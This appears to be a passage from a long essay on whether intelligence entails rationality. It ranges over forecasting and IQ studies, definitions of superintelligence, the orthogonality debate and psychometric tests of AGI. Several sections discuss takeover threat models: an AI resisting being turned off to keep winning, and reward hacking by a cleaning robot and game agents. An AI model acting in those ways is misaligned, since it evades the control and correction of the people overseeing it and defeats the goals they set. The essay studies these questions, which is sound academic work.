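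The organisers measured errors with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared error on "yes" plus the squared error on "no". A forecaster who gives an outcome an 80% chance scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28, if it doesn't. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.5.

According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25 in the first year, about what someone would score by always giving the right answer a probability of 65%. The other participants scored 0.37, about what someone would score by always giving it 57%. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

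In 2015, Mellers and her colleagues compared possible reasons for such differences in 743 forecasters over two years. The correlations with accuracy were roughly these:

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of times a person updated each forecast | 0.5 |
| Time spent thinking about questions | 0.3 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.2 |
| Political knowledge | 0.2 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.1 |

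Effort appears to matter most, but the figure for updating probably exaggerates its benefit. Forecasts become easier as the deadline approaches, so people who keep revising theirs benefit from news that arrives after others have stopped. People may also update more often on subjects they already understand. The figure for open-mindedness may be low partly because it came from a questionnaire, and people are poor judges of how open-minded they are.

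The figure for intelligence is probably too low, because the volunteers were more able than the general public. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary forecasters scored higher than about 70% of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, and superforecasters higher than about 80%. Those percentiles are equivalent to IQs of about 108 and 113. The tournament therefore can't show how well people with IQs of 85 would have done with the same effort.

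Intelligence seems to have been a small part of what made superforecasters exceptional. An advantage of five IQ points is a third of a standard deviation. If IQ and accuracy correlate at 0.2, that predicts an advantage in accuracy of only about 0.07 standard deviations, whereas superforecasters came from the top 2% of participants.

The organisers gave randomly chosen forecasters a course in probabilistic reasoning. It took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Forecasters randomly assigned to teams also did better. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports a difference between teams and individuals with similar training of 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second.

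Training and teamwork therefore improved forecasts without raising anyone's IQ. The evidence that intelligence improves forecasts is only a correlation between people, although it makes sense that quick learners would take in more relevant information. The tournament did not test raising general intelligence, so its results cannot show how much that would have helped.

### IQ and forecasts of one's own lifespan

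Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, used genetic data to look for a causal effect of intelligence. His study, *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), covered 3,946 people over 50 in England, who estimated their chances of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Researchers interviewed them repeatedly between 2002 and 2019.

Dawson compared each answer with the probability from national life tables. These tables describe average people, so a sick smoker who expects to die early may be right to differ from them. Dawson therefore adjusted for health, smoking and how long people's parents had lived. After these adjustments, the average error was about 18 percentage points.

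Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, reports that prediction errors were nearly 20% smaller for each standard deviation of IQ, which would reduce the average error from 18 points to between 14 and 15. The 20% figure matches Dawson's estimate from genetic data. The direct association with measured IQ was about half as large. People with lower IQs also gave less stable answers from one interview to the next. They were more often wrong in both directions, though Dawson had expected them to be too optimistic.

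The genetic method is called Mendelian randomisation. Chance determines which of a parent's gene variants a child inherits, much as it determines who joins which group in a randomised experiment. Researchers add up many variants linked to IQ to make a polygenic score. They then divide the difference in error size between people with higher and lower scores by the difference in their IQs. If people one standard deviation higher on the polygenic score have IQs 0.2 standard deviations higher and make errors 4% smaller, the estimated effect of a full standard deviation of IQ is a reduction in error size of 4% / 0.2, or 20%.

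This calculation assumes that the variants affect forecasts only through IQ. If a quarter of the 4% came from genes that make people more careful, the true effect of IQ would be 15%, not 20%. The variants could also affect forecasts through schooling. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* used similar genetic methods and found that intelligence increases schooling about as much as schooling increases intelligence. A variant could therefore lead someone to stay in education, where they learn about probability, even if a higher IQ does nothing further to improve their forecasts. Dawson controlled for education, but researchers can't measure everything that people learn.

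Genetic inheritance is also most strictly random between siblings, who receive different selections of genes from the same parents. Among unrelated people, a high polygenic score can be associated with having able parents who provided a more stimulating home. Dawson adjusted for ancestry and for parents' education and occupations, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. In the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, he says only that low cognitive ability "may causally contribute" to more biased assessments.

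Accuracy is also different from rationality. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* argues that rational people can often be expected to be miscalibrated, meaning, for example, that events they consider 80% likely happen more or less than 80% of the time. Someone who has never seen a life table might estimate life expectancy sensibly from the ages at which relatives died and still be far from the national average. Some of intelligent people's advantage may therefore come from having better information rather than from reasoning better.

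Dawson and a doctoral student, Yuyuan Wang, are now studying whether people act on these expectations. According to Dolan, early results suggest that people with high IQs, but not those with low IQs, invest more for retirement if they expect to live longer. If this holds up, intelligence would be related to both instrumental and epistemic rationality in the same decision. But people with low incomes may have nothing to invest however long they expect to live, so the comparison needs to account for income.

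Even a perfect genetic study would compare people whose abilities had differed since childhood. Those with higher IQs would have had decades to use their extra ability to learn about health, money and probability before they estimated their life expectancy for a study. An adult whose IQ suddenly rose by 15 points would lack that extra learning, and might at first forecast little better than before.

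## Defining superintelligence as skill at achieving goals

The findings about people suggest an argument about superintelligence:

1. A superintelligence is a system with far more of the quality that makes some people more intelligent than others.
2. IQ tests measure that quality.
3. Having a great deal of it does not guarantee that someone is rational.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence need not be rational.

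The human evidence supports premise 3 only within the human range. The argument depends on it holding far above that range, and simple extrapolation suggests the premise might not hold there. If IQ and rationality correlated at 0.54 however high IQ rose, people with an IQ of 200 would average 3.6 standard deviations above the mean in rationality, and only about 1 in 100,000 of them would be less rational than the average person. Nobody can check this, because on a bell curve fewer than one person in ten billion has an IQ of 200. But if the human correlations are any guide, a mind with far more of what IQ tests measure would probably be more rational than most people.

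The argument is stronger for biases that hardly correlate with IQ. If ability makes no difference to myside bias, for example, then by extrapolation a superintelligence would be as prone to it as anyone else.

Several well-known definitions of intelligence and superintelligence also conflict with premise 1 or premise 2.

### Outperforming people

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence similarly in a 2014 book, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

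Weighing evidence, estimating probabilities and choosing between options are all intellectual activities. A machine that did them no better than people would therefore not meet Good's definition, however well it solved matrix puzzles. Anyone who accepts the definition has to reject premise 1, unless they think that increasing whatever makes people intelligent would also improve all these activities.

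A machine could meet Good's definition without being fully rational, because outperforming people is a lower standard than following the norms of logic and probability. In the Atlanta study, people's answers to the numerical base-rate problems were off by an average of 41 percentage points. A machine that was off by 10 points would do far better than people but still wouldn't be following Bayes' rule. Good's word "can" also allows for a machine that reasons well when someone prompts it and carelessly the rest of the time, like the Harvard students who could have solved the bat-and-ball puzzle but didn't.

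### Intelligence as success at goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used a definition of intelligence closer to theories of rationality: "something like instrumental rationality", or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this definition, premise 2 is false, because a system that kept choosing actions that defeated its own goals would be unintelligent, whatever its IQ score.

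Bostrom avoided calling this quality rationality because some philosophers expect more of a rational person than skill at achieving goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but he points out that the man could still be highly intelligent. He might, for example, be very good at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

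Bostrom also allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. His definition therefore rules out a superintelligence that is generally bad at pursuing its goals, but not one that pursues them badly in a few domains.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reached a similar definition by comparing psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Most of these describe someone who deals successfully with surroundings they do not fully know in advance. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". One of the definitions they compared, by David Wechsler, includes the ability to "think rationally". Wechsler designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, though these may measure something narrower than his definition.

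Legg and Hutter agree that machines and people can have the same quality in different amounts, as premise 1 requires, but they do not think IQ is a suitable measure of it. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, and machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. They also equate intelligence with success at achieving goals, and regard reasoning, planning and abstract thought as causes of that success. A machine could achieve the same success through capacities that no human has.

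In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm object to comparing machines with people. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines may turn out to be more moral than humans, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm answered that "machine intelligence has little to do with IQ", or with the human minds and societies that might explain the link with crime. The same objection applies to the argument that a superintelligence would be irrational because clever people often are. Muehlhauser and Helm prefer the term "machine superoptimizer", because people associate "intelligent" with unrelated virtues such as reliability.

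### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter also gave their definition a mathematical form, which they summarise in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007). An agent acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ in a set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
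| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far |
| E | All the environments that a computer program could generate |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, up to a fixed limit |
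| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of environment μ. Each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

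Suppose there are only two environments, each with a left and a right button. In one, the left button always pays. Its shortest program is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8. In the other, the paying button alternates between left and right. Its shortest program is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32. The most that any agent can earn in either is 1. One agent always presses left, while another tries both buttons until it finds the pattern:

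| | Always presses left | Looks for the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Reward when the left button always pays | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Reward when the paying button alternates | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Universal intelligence | 0.141 | 0.138 |

The agent that always presses left scores 1/8 × 1.0 + 1/32 × 0.5, or 0.141. It narrowly wins without learning anything, because the environment that suits it counts four times as much as the other. If the alternating environment had a 4-bit program, its weight would be 1/16, and the agent that looks for the pattern would win by 0.163 to 0.156. The real measure includes infinitely many environments, and an agent that never learns would do badly in a great many of them. But the weights can decide which of two agents counts as more intelligent, and they depend partly on the programming language, since a pattern that is short to describe in one language may take longer in another.

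*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to base intelligence on the quality of decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights act as prior probabilities, so if the real world is not as simple as they imply, an agent could score highly and still make poor decisions in it.

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which environment it is probably in, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that, for the same reason, a practical test based on the formula has to approximate it.

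This definition therefore incorporates expected utility theory, with reward in place of utility. An agent that neglects base rates or contradicts itself will usually get less reward and so score lower. A superintelligence in this sense would have to be highly rational, at least instrumentally.

Under this definition, epistemic rationality counts only when it helps an agent achieve its goals. Kahan and his colleagues argued that a false belief about gun control can serve a person well if it helps them keep their friends. Similarly, in an environment that rewarded agents for agreeing with their neighbours, an agent that always agreed would score better than one that followed the evidence. An agent that voiced agreement but privately held an accurate belief could earn the same reward, but it would get no extra credit for the accurate belief.

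Muehlhauser and Helm accept Legg's informal definition but not the formula, because it covers only agents that pursue rewards. A cleaning robot might find a way to send itself the reward signal, and would then collect a great deal of reward while the floor stayed dirty. Muehlhauser and Helm would measure success at a wider range of goals, including goals about the state of the world.

Any goal-based definition needs a way to decide what the goal is. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that rationality is hard, if not impossible, to define without a goal. He also remarks that behaviour people considered irrational often looks rational once they identify the appropriate goal. But an observer with enough freedom to choose goals afterwards could call any behaviour intelligent. For example, a gambler who loses his savings has succeeded if his goal was to lose them. The formula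 avoids this problem because each environment comes with its own rewards.

If superintelligence means exceptional skill at achieving goals, the human data can't show that a superintelligence would be irrational. They could still help predict whether developers will create one by improving the sort of abilities IQ tests measure. A system might become far better at matrix puzzles and mathematics without becoming equally good at pursuing goals, in which case it would not be a superintelligence in this sense.

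### Whether improving one ability improves others

Good expected an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He points out that an argument for an intelligence explosion need not assume that intelligence is a single thing. It requires an ability, G, that makes a system better at building successors with even more of G. Skill at programming might be such an ability. G must also bring with it another ability, H, that people care about, such as skill at science.

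Chalmers distinguishes two ways H could depend on G. If G strictly tracks H, a system with more G than another has at least proportionately more H. If G loosely tracks H, a large enough amount of G guarantees any given level of H, but the amount needed may be enormous. Suppose G starts at 1 and doubles ten times, reaching 1,024. With strict tracking, H also grows at least 1,024-fold. If H starts at 1 and gains only one point with each doubling, it reaches 11. G still loosely tracks H in this case, because H would eventually pass any level if G kept doubling. If H could never rise above 3, even loose tracking would fail.

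Loose tracking is enough for Chalmers's conclusion about H. If H is rationality, the human evidence counts against strict tracking but does not rule out loose tracking. When intelligence and rationality correlate at 0.54, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the more rational about 68% of the time. Strict tracking would require this in every pair. Loose tracking depends on what happens at extremely high levels of G, which no study of humans can observe.

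Chalmers warns that abilities which correlate in humans may not correlate in artificial systems. He also expects intelligence to correlate less strongly with some capacities, perhaps including wisdom, than with others, such as calculation. He calls the possibility that G correlates with no interesting abilities a "correlation obstacle", but doubts that it would prevent an explosion.

One of his reasons is that the correlation does not have to hold in every kind of system. If developers can find one kind in which improving G also improves H, they can keep building that kind. For example, myside bias might be unrelated to ability in humans but shrink as ability increases in some artificial design.

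His other reason is that G could help a system build successors with more H, even if G did not increase the system's own H. For example, a statistician who often neglects base rates in daily life can write a program that applies Bayes' rule every time. A teacher who marks essays more generously when she agrees with them can't easily stop, but she can design a marking scheme that gives no credit for opinions.

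The low correlations in humans would then be less of an obstacle, if designers see the need for such measures. West, Meserve and Stanovich found that more able students were no better at recognising their own biases. If the same is true of designers, including artificial ones, they may see no reason to build a more rational successor, even if they have the skill.

### Whether the case for existential risk uses two meanings of intelligence

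Bostrom's definition is part of an argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning here that it could cause human extinction. In 2012 he proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

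The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid.

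In the premise about control, "intelligence" means human general intelligence, but much more of it. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes they change them as a result. A system that far exceeded people in every domain should be able to do this too, so it might decide that making paperclips does not matter much. The orthogonality thesis would then be doubtful.

If intelligence is only skill at reaching a given goal, the orthogonality thesis is plausible. Müller and Cannon accept that such a system could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, but doubt that this kind of intelligence is enough to pose an existential risk. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To threaten humanity's existence, a Go program would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that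 it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could realise this could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

They compare the two sorts of intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, and a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is. The general may even decide to lose a battle to win the war. That decision is also instrumental, since she still wants to win the war, so the example does not show that she judges her goals independently.

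The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a broader version of this point in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He finds it hard to think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he argues that both premises can use the instrumental meaning. On his account, a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but its only standard for comparing that goal with others would be the goal itself. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would therefore keep that goal if it expected to make a million paperclips by keeping it and a thousand by switching to protecting ecosystems.

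The paperclip maker would change its goal in unusual circumstances. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem protection as its goal. The paperclip maker would accept because accepting results in more paperclips than refusing.

Häggström also answers the question about which thoughts a Go program could have by distinguishing the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. It could likewise consider whether killing all humans would be bad. If "bad" means winning fewer games of Go, and killing everyone would not reduce its wins, the claim is false and the system will reject it.

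This reply depends on "bad" having no meaning independent of the agent's goals, and Häggström admits that it might have one. His reasoning would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, and argues that some risk remains as long as it might be false. For example, suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% if the combination is false and zero if it is true. If they think it has a 30% chance of being true, the overall risk is 7%.

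This dispute is mostly separate from the gap psychologists measure between intelligence and rationality. When they use bias tasks, they take people's goals as given, whereas Müller and Cannon ask whether intelligence would lead an agent to better goals. That question is closer to Parfit's about the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, and researchers can't answer it by correlating IQ with performance on the Linda problem.

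Evidence about humans does bear on whether an agent that can reflect on its goals will actually do so. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. Häggström thinks it is unclear how often a superintelligence would reflect on a final goal, and suggests that this could depend on its design. Research on myside bias supports his caution, since cognitive ability seems to help students set their opinions aside only when they are told to.

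Häggström's prediction that an AI will keep its goal also assumes that the AI compares its options consistently. A system that is very good at solving problems but prone to human-like framing effects might abandon its goal if someone described the change attractively enough. Its behaviour would then be harder to predict, though not necessarily safer. Bostrom's definition makes such a failure unlikely but does not rule it out, because he allows a superintelligence to lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

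### Whether a superintelligence must be moral

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung considers two arguments that a superintelligence would have good goals, one of which is that moral reasoning is closely connected to other kinds of reasoning. Peter Railton, also a philosopher, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, a system that became superintelligent would probably acquire moral abilities in the process.

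Dung replies that moral ability differs from moral motivation. A superintelligence could give the best available answers about what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about any of it. If it wanted only paperclips, its knowledge of ethics would give it no reason to want anything else.

The other argument relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. If objective moral truths exist and a superintelligence knows them, internalism seems to imply that it will be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, and 41% did so for internalism.

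Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not a prediction of how intelligent agents behave. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, but that would not make it any less dangerous.

Dung distinguishes knowing from caring, much as Stanovich distinguishes reasoning capacity from the reflective mind, which includes a person's goals. But Dung's paperclip maker succeeds by its own standards, unlike people with dysrationalia. His reply would hold even if IQ and rationality correlated perfectly. The evidence from humans is more relevant to Railton's argument, which starts from the ability to respond properly to evidence. High intelligence in the IQ sense would not guarantee that ability if a system can be very good at solving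 problems but poor at weighing evidence against its own position.

Dung finds further support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by rewarding some results and not others. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify, even a pointless one. Some systems meant to play a video game learned to move in circles indefinitely because this kept earning rewards. This looks stupid to someone who wants the system to play the game properly, but it is highly effective at earning the reward the developers specified.

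It is less clear whether the same freedom extends to a superintelligence. Dung leaves open whether developers could choose any reward they like and still train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some rewards would work, broad ability would restrict the goals a superintelligence could have.

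## Defining machine intelligence by human test batteries, or without a single scale

Definitions of intelligence based on success at goals are hard to turn into a test, because nobody can test a system on every goal in every environment. Some researchers therefore define machine intelligence using psychometrics, the methods psychologists developed to measure people's mental abilities. Others deny that any single scale could rank people and machines together.

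### IQ beyond the human range

The simplest way to measure a machine's intelligence would be to give it an IQ test and report the score. In his 2014 book, Bostrom warned against picturing a superintelligence as a person with an enormous IQ, as people often do. If we somehow learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, we would still have no idea what it could do.

The problem is that an IQ only shows where a person ranks among other people, and far above the mean there are soon no people left to rank:

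| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People with this IQ or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 205 | 7 | 1 in 780 billion |

An IQ score is a rank, and a score of 205 implies a population larger than the number of people who have ever lived, which is just over 100 billion by common estimates. Even 160 is hard to measure, because if testers set the scale with a sample of 2,000 people, there is only about a 6% chance that the sample includes anyone that able.

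A rank also doesn't show how much ability someone has, just as coming second in a race doesn't show how fast someone ran. The rank depends on the comparison group, too. When average scores were rising by three points a decade, a person with an average score would have scored about 115 against the norms from fifty years earlier.

The same flaw affects the estimate that people with an IQ of 200 would average 3.6 standard deviations above the mean in rationality. The estimate treats IQ as a quantity that keeps going up, like height.

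Language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, as the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. A person who does well on these tests will probably also have a good vocabulary and a good memory, because such abilities correlate among people. They may not correlate in the same way among machines.

Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) complains that the media mislead the public by judging AI with IQ tests and college entrance exams. Chen wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we compare two people or two machines, which requires terms that apply equally to both. "Memory" doesn't qualify because we can add memory to a computer but not to a person. Some IQ subtests have a similar weakness. Repeating digits backwards strains a person's memory, but a program that still has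 access to the digits only has to copy them in reverse.

### General intelligence as a pattern of correlations

Gilles Gignac, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and Eva Szodorai borrow psychometric methods but not the IQ scale. They define artificial intelligence as a system's "maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring", meaning a task with objectively correct answers. This definition concerns the best a system can do, whereas Stanovich thinks rationality depends largely on how someone usually thinks. A system could therefore be highly intelligent by this definition and still reason carelessly most of the time.

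Computer scientists usually take "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean ability at about the human level. Gignac and Szodorai instead use the term for the tendency of AI systems that do well on one kind of task to do well on others. People show this pattern at every level of ability, so weak AI systems could show it too. Because a correlation requires many systems, researchers using this definition can ask whether a group of systems has a general factor and where one system stands on it, but not whether that system, taken alone, is generally intelligent.

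In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) examined how the scores of 591 language models correlated across 12 tests of mathematics, specialist knowledge, reading and common sense. All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. How the abilities group below that factor is less certain, because Ilić and Gignac had expected four groups, and when that statistical model failed they fitted another to the same data.

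The correlations were high partly because the tests were very reliable, and some had thousands of questions. But the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average. The selection of tests was also narrow and included nothing on spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this but note that even the verbal parts of the Wechsler IQ tests correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

Many language models are modified copies of others, which complicates the comparison with people. The researchers began with 3,862 models and removed those that looked too similar, but the rest could still share ancestors. Suppose half of them descend from a strong model and half from a weak one. The descendants of the strong model would do better on every test, so all the tests would correlate, even if improving a model's mathematics did nothing for its reading.

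Newer models also do better at almost everything, which makes test scores correlate, just as children's shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated the size of this effect using 19 models and five tests. The largest component accounted for 90% of the variance, and for 77% after he removed the trend over time. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the pattern, and training on much of the same internet text could explain another part.

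Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began releasing models that reason step by step before answering. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained four models, so the drop may be due to chance. He accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor. When he added the models one by one in order of release, the general factor never accounted for less than 90% of the variance.

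Other analyses differ in how strong a factor they find. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks, and warns that many of these benchmarks measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work in which the average correlation between tasks was only 0.56, and language modelling and reasoning formed separate factors.

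The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is a useful summary if the scores rise and fall together, but calculating it doesn't show that they do. A school can average its pupils' marks in French and swimming whether or not good swimmers are good at French. To find out whether there is a common factor, researchers have to examine the correlations between the benchmarks and check how well the index predicts each score. Even a perfect fit would show nothing about abilities that the benchmarks don't cover.

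### Scoring machines on ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use psychometrics to set a standard that a single system can meet. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a century of factor analysis of human abilities. The theory places g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

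The definition divides intelligence into ten domains, each worth up to 10 points. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. The researchers scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of a war | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Answer questions about a long document | 6 | 10 |
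| Mathematics | Solve algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a set of patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what someone says | 0 | 6 |
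| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The scores are from October 2025, and later models may have different strengths and weaknesses. GPT-5's 57% is neither an IQ nor a percentage of human intelligence. A person with full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories would have severe amnesia, a comparison the researchers make. They recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system could total 90% and still be unable to remember anything new.

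Hendrycks and colleagues take their categories from human psychology but don't assume that g exists in machines. Among people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other tests, but they doubt that this necessarily holds for AI, so they give fluid reasoning no extra weight. Puzzles like Raven's matrices contribute at most 4 points out of 100.

The scale stops at 100%, so it can't distinguish a superintelligence from a highly proficient adult. For superintelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues use Bostrom's definition.

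*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises this approach for its long tradition of test construction and its precise standard of comparison, but notes that the definition does not specify whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. This matters for rationality because best and usual performance can differ widely.

None of the ten domains includes calibration, resistance to bias or consistent choice, although some of the tests come close. In the probability section, the test-taker has to work out how likely an airline is to overbook a flight, given how many passengers are certain to turn up and the chance that each of the others will. This requires calculation, but the question has no obvious lure toward a wrong answer.

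The nearest thing to a calibration test is a test for hallucinations, or invented facts. One question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. Avoiding such errors is part of epistemic rationality, but a calibrated system would also have to be right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure.

Other tests involve parts of rational thinking. In one, the system has to work out a rule for sorting cards and abandon it when the feedback changes, which is a simple form of updating beliefs. Another is the Stroop task, which the Atlanta study used to measure attention control. In a planning problem, the system has to plan a 14-day trip that meets a list of requirements, but it is given the goal, and every plan is either right or wrong.

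To catch systems that have memorised the answers, the researchers advise testers to reword the questions. Rewording could expose a system that gives different answers to the same factual question, but it would not reveal whether a system's preference for a health programme depends on how the programme is described, because none of the tests includes questions about such preferences. A system could therefore score 100% and still be as prone to framing effects as people are.

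### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that AI is moving along a line from below human intelligence to above it. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI systems that far exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with strengths and weaknesses that go together in unfamiliar ways. Even within one subject, it might show superhuman insight and also make mistakes that few people would make.

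Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success at goals in a range of environments, but they don't think anyone can turn that into a single number without being arbitrary. Someone has to divide the possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts, and another choice would be just as reasonable. For example, GPT-5 gets 57% if we weight the ten domains equally, 63% if we leave out long-term memory storage, and 32% if storage counts for half and the other nine share the rest equally.

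Defenders of test batteries can reply that some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. The weights matter when each of the two being compared is better at something. For example, a person may be worse than GPT-5 at mathematics but better at remembering yesterday's conversation.

Another reply is that a single number loses little information if the abilities it summarises correlate strongly, as they do across AI benchmarks in the factor analyses. Human abilities also correlated positively in every study that Carroll reanalysed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore get only weak support from the psychologist Howard Gardner, whom they cite for the view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly.

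Factor analysis can miss a weakness that every system has. If all the models score zero on storing new memories, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. The general factor could then be very strong even though none of the models can store new memories, which nearly every person can do. So a strong general factor among AI systems doesn't show that they are on the same scale as people.

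Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against reading too much into a single failure. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another by changing an image in ways that people can't see. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that are invisible to people, though critics conclude from such mistakes that the programs don't understand what they are looking at. Humans also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

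Psychologists designed bias tasks to test rationality by looking for mistakes people make. A machine that gets the Linda problem right may still make errors that no psychologist thought to test for, because no human makes them. Conversely, one absurd answer would not show that the machine reasons poorly in general.

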